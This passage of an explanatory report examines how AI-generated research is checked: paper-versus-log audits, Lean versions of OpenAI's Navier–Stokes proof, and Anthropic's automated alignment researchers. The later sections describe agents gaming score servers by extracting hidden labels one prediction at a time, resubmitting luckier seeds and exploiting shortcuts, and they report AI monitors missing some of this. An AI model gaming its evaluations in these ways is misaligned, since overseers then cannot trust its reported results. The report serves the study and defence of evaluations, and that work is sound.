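Astra also ranks first in the checker's figures, which don't depend on an AI's opinion. But those figures cover only four of Astra's papers, because many submissions had too much data for the checker to process.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same questions. Like Astra, it ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's, and Anthropic's above the open-weight models. But it passed 12 papers on integrity where Astra had passed six, and the two agreed on only 22 of the 30. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference was small enough to be chance. OpenAI's lead is therefore probably real, but Opus 5.5 would probably have found fewer than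 the 114 failures reported.

Lee and colleagues tested their judge against the scientists who had set the problems. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written papers per problem and commented on them. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether the papers had achieved their aim. Its questions covered 125 of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and its verdicts matched theirs on 83% of those 125. The questions covered 55 of the 73 criticisms of scientific quality, with 64% agreement. One scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story, a criticism that is hard to turn into a question with a definite answer.

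Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the papers, so the tests can't show whether Astra would judge its own work more leniently. The scientists commented on the papers, but none of their three questions required them to audit the logs, so their answers are little evidence about the integrity failures. There were no full successes, so nobody could test whether the judge would recognise one.

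Lee and colleagues also measured how consistent the judge was. When Astra graded 52 papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 45 of them. Opus 5.5 did so for 36. This variation is one reason to combine several gradings, but combining them doesn't correct a mistake that the judge may repeat each time.

All-or-nothing grading exaggerates the differences between agents. The average paper had about 18 integrity questions. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each question, and the questions are independent, it passes all 18 in about 70% of its papers (0.98¹⁸). At 90% per question this drops to 15%, and at 65% to less than one paper in 2,000. But a more lenient rule would change the overall result little. If passing 90% of the questions were enough, 104 papers would still fail on integrity, and only 12 would meet the scientists' conditions.

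The agents differ too much for one verdict on AI-written papers in general. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the integrity questions and Opus 5.5 passed 90%, so these results may soon be out of date. Some of the gap may come from the software around the models, because a routine that checked for finished work failed more often for some of the Claude agents.

Opus 5.5's results also show how a judge can miss problems. Opus 5.5 did well with Astra, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Astra had only two or three questions per paper about the source of numbers, so it may have checked mainly the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand, too few to explain the gap, and found that some had a proper source while others appeared in no file.

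### What corresponds to a crack

In AI-generated research, the nearest equivalent of a crack is a disagreement between the paper and the execution log. Cracks are good evidence because they come from the structure itself rather than the designer's idea of it, just as a log comes from the experiment rather than the agent's description of it.

Engineers could infer something about the danger from the width of the Miami cracks, because steel inside the joint had to stretch or break for them to open so far. A discrepancy between a paper and its log is harder to interpret. A model trained for 320 rounds instead of 400 may work just as well, while a single wrong label can reverse a conclusion. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent accurately reported what it did, and the experiment may still have been a bad one.

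Some signs of trouble are in the results, as when GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage disappeared once it used all the data. A reader can notice these without any files if the agent reports them. Discrepancies in a log are harder to see than the cracks in Miami, which grew until everyone on the project knew about them. A missing run doesn't become more obvious with time, and nobody will notice it unless they compare the files with the plan.

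A log is also only as reliable as the program that writes it. If an agent writes a program that prints "accuracy 0.92", the log will contain that line whether or not the program measured anything. It is safer for the system that runs the agent to record every command itself, with start and finish times and copies of the files, and to store that record where the agent can't change it. A reader can then check whether a training run lasted long enough to be real, and whether the agent wrote its plan before seeing the results.

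Such a record also shows how many times the agent tried. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents' papers mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts show that the agents knew. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the study removed the selection that its rules didn't allow. Even so, every number in those papers could have had a proper source in the files.

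Someone who has only the finished paper is like an engineer who judges the Miami bridge from its drawings, which didn't show the cracks. A reader needs the code or the records to detect any of the three most common faults in the 135 papers, yet 128 of the papers came without adequate files, although the instructions had asked for them. Ding and colleagues found that developers of research systems seldom release these records outside such tests. When a log is missing, the reader has only the agent's claim as evidence for a result, though the result may still be true, since an agent may compute a number and never save it.

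Checking the records takes little time when they exist. The judge needed about 28 minutes per paper, about 3% of the time it took to produce one. The person or system that checks them should have the original plan and the power to hold the paper back. In Miami, the inspectors watched the cracks while the crew tightened the rods and saw no growth before the bridge fell.

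## Machine-checked proof: OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

Unlike the report of an experiment, a mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to decide whether the conclusion follows. But AI-generated proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong line can invalidate them. Proof-checking software such as Lean can check every line.

### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. It is true for 0, so it is enough to show that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. This follows from the identity

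(n + 1)³ − (n + 1) = (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1)

By assumption, 6 divides n³ − n. Either n or n + 1 is even, so 6 also divides 3n(n + 1), and therefore the sum.

In Lean, the author writes the claim as a formal statement and the proof as instructions for deriving it from axioms and earlier theorems. Lean expands the instructions into a complete chain of small steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. If a mistyped term makes an equation false, Lean rejects the proof. The author also can't justify a step by calling it clear. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean reports it, and a reader can list every axiom the proof uses.

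This means nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. Eigner and colleagues point out that a finder's error can make a check fail but can't make a false statement pass. A bug in the kernel could let a false statement pass, which is a good reason to keep the kernel small and to run important proofs through a second, separately written checker.

When Lean accepts a theorem about all numbers, the theorem holds for all numbers. None of the engineers' checks gives a guarantee this strong. Halving the load on the Sleipner wall gave the correct shear but not the wall's strength. A second model may rest on the same theory as the first, and a load test covers only the load applied. Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps even if the AI systems that wrote and translated the proof tend to miss the same errors. But Lean couldn't give engineers the same guarantee about a real structure. It could have confirmed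 that the Norwegian code's formula gives a strength of 120 metres of water, but not that the formula is right for real concrete.

People still have to read the assumptions and the conclusion. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) measured how much reading this takes. Two AI agents each solved four small scientific problems, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool, and proved their answers in Lean. The eight proofs came to 2,277 lines, and a person had to read 292 of them, about an eighth.

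### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean that the equations no longer described a real fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

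On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can form. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model worked on it concurrently and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a version of the proof that Lean accepted. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks. A smooth external force acts on the fluid, and the total energy stays finite.

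The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would take more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Nobody has to read them to trust the theorem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can rerun the Lean check without taking OpenAI's word for it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was struck that OpenAI published the Lean version together with the written one, since formalisation had been extremely tedious until very recently.

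The theorem is proved. That left open whether the written proof is also correct, and whether this was the theorem mathematicians had wanted.

### Four derivatives or five

OpenAI describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found places where the code and the paper prove different things.

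They first use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that factorisation gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the result compiled. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result would have gone on believing the false proof.

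One mismatch between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version is in a lemma that recovers a function φ from F, which is φ's rate of change along a fixed direction. F repeats in two directions. The written paper bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean version needs m + 5 derivatives of F, so it proves a weaker estimate.

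A reader can check by hand that four extra derivatives are enough. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies. Each extra derivative of F tightens the bound on waves of frequency k by a factor of k. Recovering φ uses up one of these factors, so four extra derivatives leave waves no larger than about 1/k³. The number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k, so together they contribute at most about k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which has a finite sum over all k. The Lean proof uses terms of 1/k⁴ instead, which requires a fifth derivative.

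This mismatch is therefore probably harmless. The written estimate appears to be right, and the Lean proof doesn't use it. But Lean never checked the written estimate, so a reader needs a separate argument like this one to trust it.

The other mismatch, which is harder to assess, is in a bound on the effect of pressure. OpenAI uses this bound to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the written one doesn't, but it holds at every moment, while the written one holds at almost every moment. The two proofs also use different inequalities, and the written proof relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof avoids.

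Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches at both places, and it answered in about three minutes each time. They said in their questions that they were concerned, which may have encouraged it to find something, but anyone can compare the formulas in the two files.

They blame the way AI systems translate proofs. A system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards keeping the author's argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system has to find a different one to succeed.

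Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They want it to go through the same peer review as any other proof. Mathematicians have begun to rework it, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) reworks the construction of the flow.

The written proof matters even though the theorem is true, because other researchers use the proof in their own work. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on the main theorem, which Lean has checked. But *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) takes detailed properties of the vortex from statements in the manuscript. If one of those statements were wrong, the main theorem would still be true, but the second paper's description of the vortex might be wrong.

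### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, though a better translator would make fewer mistakes. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, n doesn't exist, and neither does r.

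This happens with the equation x + y = n, which always has the solution x = n, y = 0. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts a proof about a number the textbook never properly defined.

It is easy to see that x + y = n has no smallest n if x and y can be any integers. But for polynomial equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always tell whether a smallest n exists. This would be true even if the program could consult an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

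This limit is less severe in practice than it sounds, because few papers define numbers this way. It applies to a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text, and one that can answer "undecided" avoids it. The theorem also doesn't show that people would do better on the hard cases, since a mathematician may be just as unable to tell whether n exists. But when a sentence has two possible readings, its author can say which one they meant.

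A Meta project is better evidence about ordinary texts. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon found serious errors. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who examined it couldn't find any that were formalised accurately. The checking systems may have made the same kinds of mistake as the translators, and Lean couldn't detect the errors because the code compiled.

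### A fluid with a force

A proof is irrelevant if its main theorem is mistranslated into formal language, though a mistranslated lemma can be harmless. This was a real danger for Navier–Stokes. In January 2026, a Lean user judged an earlier formal version of the prize problem to be wrong, and remembered it as mostly AI-generated (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). Lean would have accepted a correct proof of that version, but the proof would not have settled the prize problem.

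OpenAI's result raised a different problem, because the Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a repeating pattern (B). C and D are that a fluid can break down in these same settings, possibly under a smooth external force. OpenAI had some groups of agents try to prove A and B and others try to prove C and D, and it succeeded in proving C and D.

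A and C could both be true, because a fluid left alone might always stay smooth even though a carefully chosen force can make it break down. OpenAI's theorem therefore doesn't settle A. A proof of breakdown without a force would have disproved A and also proved C, since C allows a force of zero.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most groups had been looking for breakdown without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the Clay problem was settled but added, "The most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who worked with Martínez-Zoroa to develop the method of breaking fluids with forces, replied that including a force makes complete sense because every known fluid is subject to one.

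OpenAI's announcement mentioned the force, named statements C and D, and said the company did not intend to claim the prize. But a reader who saw only "a solution" in the opening sentence could easily miss which version of the problem OpenAI had solved. The company's agents also proved that a frictionless fluid can break down with no force.

The objection is that the force is so contrived. OpenAI's proof starts with the desired flow, substitutes it into the equations, and takes whatever is left over as the force. The hard part is keeping that force smooth while the speed of the flow grows without limit.

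*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions* concerns analytic forces, whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere. Uniform gravity and a force of zero are both analytic. OpenAI's force isn't, because it is zero outside a limited region but not inside it. Howlett reports that a follow-up proof by three mathematicians rules out extending OpenAI's method to a fluid with no force acting on it. The paper covers only flows that share certain properties with OpenAI's vortex, so a different kind of flow might still break down.

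*Density of Forces* partly answers the objection that the force is contrived. It shows that, by some measures of size, an arbitrarily small change can turn any smooth force into one that causes breakdown. By stricter measures, this is impossible. The known way to make the change is to insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex, so it still depends on OpenAI's special construction.

Lean has the same limitation as a program that correctly solves a model of the wrong structure. The Hartford analysis left out bracing members, and more accurate arithmetic wouldn't have corrected that. The Millennium Bridge is a closer comparison, because its designers met every written requirement, none of which covered how the crowd would behave. OpenAI's agents also met a written requirement, though many specialists cared more about another question. But an unsuitable structural model can put people in danger,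 whereas a theorem about fluids subject to a force remains true and useful. The mismatch was also easier to spot than most errors in a structural model, because the four statements are short enough for specialists to read and argue about.

### Seven hundred and nineteen manuscripts

One famous theorem attracts plenty of readers, but on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

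Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, after trying about 4,000 problems. Within four days, OpenAI had repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three, leaving 719. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which Lean would have caught in any proof that depended on it. But OpenAI had formalised only 300 of the main results, about 42%, and warned in its repository that some of the others could have issues.

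That leaves about 420 manuscripts for people to read. If each took one specialist two weeks, the total would be about 16 years of work. Some also can't be read separately. Leech and colleagues note that one proof, which shows that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either result would invalidate the proof.

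The formalised results need much less reading. Leech and colleagues found that the Lean statement for a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A specialist can check nine lines in a few minutes, though a theorem that needs new definitions takes longer. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

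### Two readings of 0.37

Eigner and colleagues designed their checking procedure for releases of this size. They say that a reader who wants to know whether a result is true needs the formal statement to match the claim, while an author who wants to know whether their own proof works also needs the formal argument to match the written one.

Once the tools have checked the fixed list of claims, the auditor goes back to the source, lists the claims again and works out which file checks each one. For a Lean file, the auditor looks for extra axioms, the word "sorry" and default values such as the 0 that Lean returns for an empty set. It translates the file back into a plain sentence, compares that with the claim, and reruns the check with altered assumptions. Finally, it records every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts. If several apply, the auditor gives the one highest in this table:

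| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Statement changed | The file answers a different question |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the file matches the claim |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed |
| Proof changed | The claim is true, but by a different argument |
| Faithful | The auditor found no difference |

By these definitions, the Navier–Stokes theorem would probably get "proof changed", and the lemma with four extra derivatives "statement changed".

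Before the tools run, a person sets the claims and what counts as success. They then review how the system interpreted any ambiguous claims, decide what to do about each mismatch, and accept or reject the final verdicts.

Eigner and colleagues tried the first stage on the earlier example, that 6 divides n³ − n, and on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, at x = 1. The system tested 0.37 both as a rounded value and as an exact one, rather than assuming it was rounded and reporting success. Lean and the Wolfram Language each proved the rounded reading and refuted the exact one. MATLAB found the value 1/e but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. The three tools took about a minute and a half in total. Whoever made the claim would then have to choose a reading.

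This demonstrates the method, but not how well it works. Eigner and colleagues didn't run the audit on the example or measure how often it finds mismatches. The same AI system also writes the code for all three tools, so they could share one misreading. The researchers suggest testing the procedure on claims with known answers.

### An attack too large to run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) links to Anthropic's list of places where the Lean versions differ from the papers. A list like this saves readers much of the work that Bastounis and colleagues did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

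The most prominent result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems related to two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier and published its assessment the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The panel had to judge how many steps the attack would take against the standards. For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack takes roughly n^(c log n) steps, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant c. The standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, log 256 is 8, so the number of steps is 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). The theorem allows c to be 1, which would mean 2⁶⁴ steps and might make the attack practical, or 16, which would mean 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

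The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the estimate was far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already out of reach. The attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards reach higher security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256. The American shear formula failed because engineers applied a rule based on small beams to a thick slab. Anthropic's theorem has the opposite problem, because it describes what happens at large n and the standards use a small n.

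*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that outside reviewers consider current data safe, but CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery won't break everything.

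Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the ones without the special structure. Lean can't check a failed search, and the value of that search depends on how hard Anthropic looked. CIRG therefore wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break, and how much effort they spent on each.

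## Alignment research scored by a measurement: Anthropic's automated researchers

Lean can't check how an AI system behaves, but people can measure some of its behaviour. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and part of it deals with faults that appear in a model's answers. For example, a researcher can count how often a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, change the training, and count again. A computer can do this counting, so it can also score a research agent's work.

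Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents did alignment research scored by a measurement and greatly raised the scores. But an agent that sees its score after every attempt can also find ways to raise it without making progress on the problem.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one. Some of the labels are wrong, and ideally the strong model learns the task without copying the mistakes.

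The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. Suppose w is 60% and c is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 65% has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap and scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the strong model is no more accurate than the weak one.

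In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, those scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

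The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh as long. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. So the scores don't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, but the agents have the advantage that another 800 hours of their work is easy to buy.

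Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the agents' two best methods on other tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The better one scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human score. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

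The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic was selling, using the company's real training system. The result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested this way. The researchers suspect they set up the test badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion. The method may also have depended on the small models it came from. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, raises a similar doubt about research on training algorithms, where agents might solve many textbook problems but fail to improve the highly tuned methods that leading companies use.

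### Raising the score without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels off the agents' computers. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned only a score, and they could submit as often as they liked. The agents found several ways to game the score, none of which the researchers had predicted.

On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also grouped the programs by the language model that had probably written them, because some models' programs were correct more often.

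Other tricks would work on almost any test. An agent could train the same method many times with different random seeds, keep the luckiest version and use it to train the next one. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, changing one answer raises the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong, which reveals the label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, but with unlimited submissions they could have recovered the whole answer key.

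Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. Readers can't easily confirm that it caught all of them, so the best method's results on maths and code are important, because labels stolen from questions about chatbot replies wouldn't help with those tasks.

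### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten known alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make a small open model less prone to it. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

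In response to the earlier gaming, the researchers required an agent to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never showed it the test questions, so it couldn't extract their labels. The agent had to describe each method before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

The evaluator tested each model on three to five benchmarks for the failure and calculated how much training had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined these figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If there is no improvement on any one of the benchmarks, the overall score is zero. This makes it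 hard for an agent to succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

These are the scores of the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
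| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
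| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

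The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The geometric mean adds to this advantage, because a person whose idea improved three benchmarks out of four got zero and had no chance to fix the fourth, while an agent could try again within the hour. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

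Luck could add a few points to the best of 150 scores, but it is very unlikely to explain a method that closes 82% of the gap. The study is good evidence that agents can search through training methods quickly and cheaply. It is weaker evidence on whether a person with the same chance to experiment would have found something better.

An AI monitor also read the agents' records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

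The true rate of cheating may be higher than Chen and colleagues found, because AI monitors miss some of it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested monitors on 169 records of research runs that all contained gaming, including some from a version of the weak-to-strong task. The median record had 264 commands, of which one was part of the gaming. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. This score doesn't show what share of cheating Chen and colleagues missed, because most of the gaming in the test was added artificially and because finding the exact command is harder than deciding that a run looks suspicious.

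### What the training cost

A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless, so each method also had to pass a check on general ability. The check used samples from three public tests of college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if, on any test, the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the untrained model's.

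Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says in its summary that the methods preserve general ability, while the version cited above says "largely preserving". The softer wording is better supported, because scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

These methods passed because the check was too coarse to reject them. The instruction test had only 200 prompts. If a model gets about 70% of them right, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, so two intervals separate only when the scores are almost 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues estimate the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check can rule out a collapse in the score but not a smaller decline. Several of the winning methods had losses just under the threshold. One would expect this from a search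 that penalises no loss below the limit, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation. With more prompts, the check would have detected smaller losses.

In a separate experiment, 12 agents spent a week training a larger model against ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused harmless requests more often. This was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice the safety gain for a less helpful model.

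### A bridge can't prepare for its load test

A benchmark has practical advantages over a load test. It gives a result in minutes, and a computer can repeat it on an exact copy of the model without wearing out the original. By contrast, engineers testing the Millennium Bridge had to recruit 2,000 people to walk on it for one evening.

But a load test is strong evidence partly because the bridge's design can't change in response to it. The earlier calculation, in which surviving a load of 80 ruled out the weakest structures, assumed that nobody had built the structure just to pass that test. A designer who cares only about passing, and knows that the test lorries will park in the middle of the span, could strengthen the middle and save money on the ends. The bridge would pass, but that would be little evidence that it could carry a lorry parked near one end.

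A research agent is in that designer's position. It tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score, so even without intending to cheat, it can keep changes that work only on the test. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes ten runs in which users kept pressing coding agents to improve a visible score. The score reached 100% in every run, while average accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. That experiment applied pressure deliberately, but in *Scientist World* (2026), where agents tried to improve on published methods, a gain on the visible measure reversed on the hidden test in only 5% to 8% of runs.

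Chen and colleagues measured the effect by letting agents optimise against one prompt-injection benchmark instead of three. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The method was specific to one way of hiding instructions, and on the other two benchmarks it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

### Hidden tests and fresh tasks

The obvious remedy is to keep some tests secret. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research system that splits its hidden data into three parts. The system uses one part to give the agents a score during the search, another to choose the final method, and the third to measure how good that method is. This helps because a test loses some of its value each time someone uses it to make a choice. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents could query the test set without limit, so the test set had become part of the search.

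Hiding the grading rules also helps. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found no deliberate gaming of its AI judge by agents that never saw the grading rules. However, one agent supported its conclusion with a score it had calculated from a simulation in which it had chosen the size of the effect.

In the August study, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the quirks of the visible benchmarks.

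A hidden test can still miss the problem if it resembles the visible one. The method that agents had optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 69.4% of the gap on the study's held-out benchmark, but it had failed on two others. Someone who saw only the held-out result would have concluded that the method worked generally. Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty with maths and code, where some of the agents' shortcuts also worked on the harder hidden questions. A hidden set can't expose an agent that relies on picking the most common answer if that answer is usually right in both sets.

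Wen and colleagues therefore recommend entirely new datasets. Chen and colleagues went further with an automated audit called Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents new situations, talks to the model being tested, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. The auditor and the agents are both Claude models, so they may overlook some of the same problems.

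The audit also showed how closely the benchmark scores tracked behaviour in new situations. Chen and colleagues audited a weak, a below-average, a middling and a winning method for two of the failures:

| Method's rank among those that passed | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
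| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came in the first half of the rise in benchmark scores. For deception, the winning method was no safer than a middling one, despite a much higher benchmark score. Chen and colleagues warn that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the benefit levels off or only slows down. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Still, the table gives reason to doubt that the last points gained on a benchmark improve safety as much as the first ones.

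An audit stops being a hidden test once agents optimise against it. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so few examples, but the figure probably overstates the improvement because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the same audit score.

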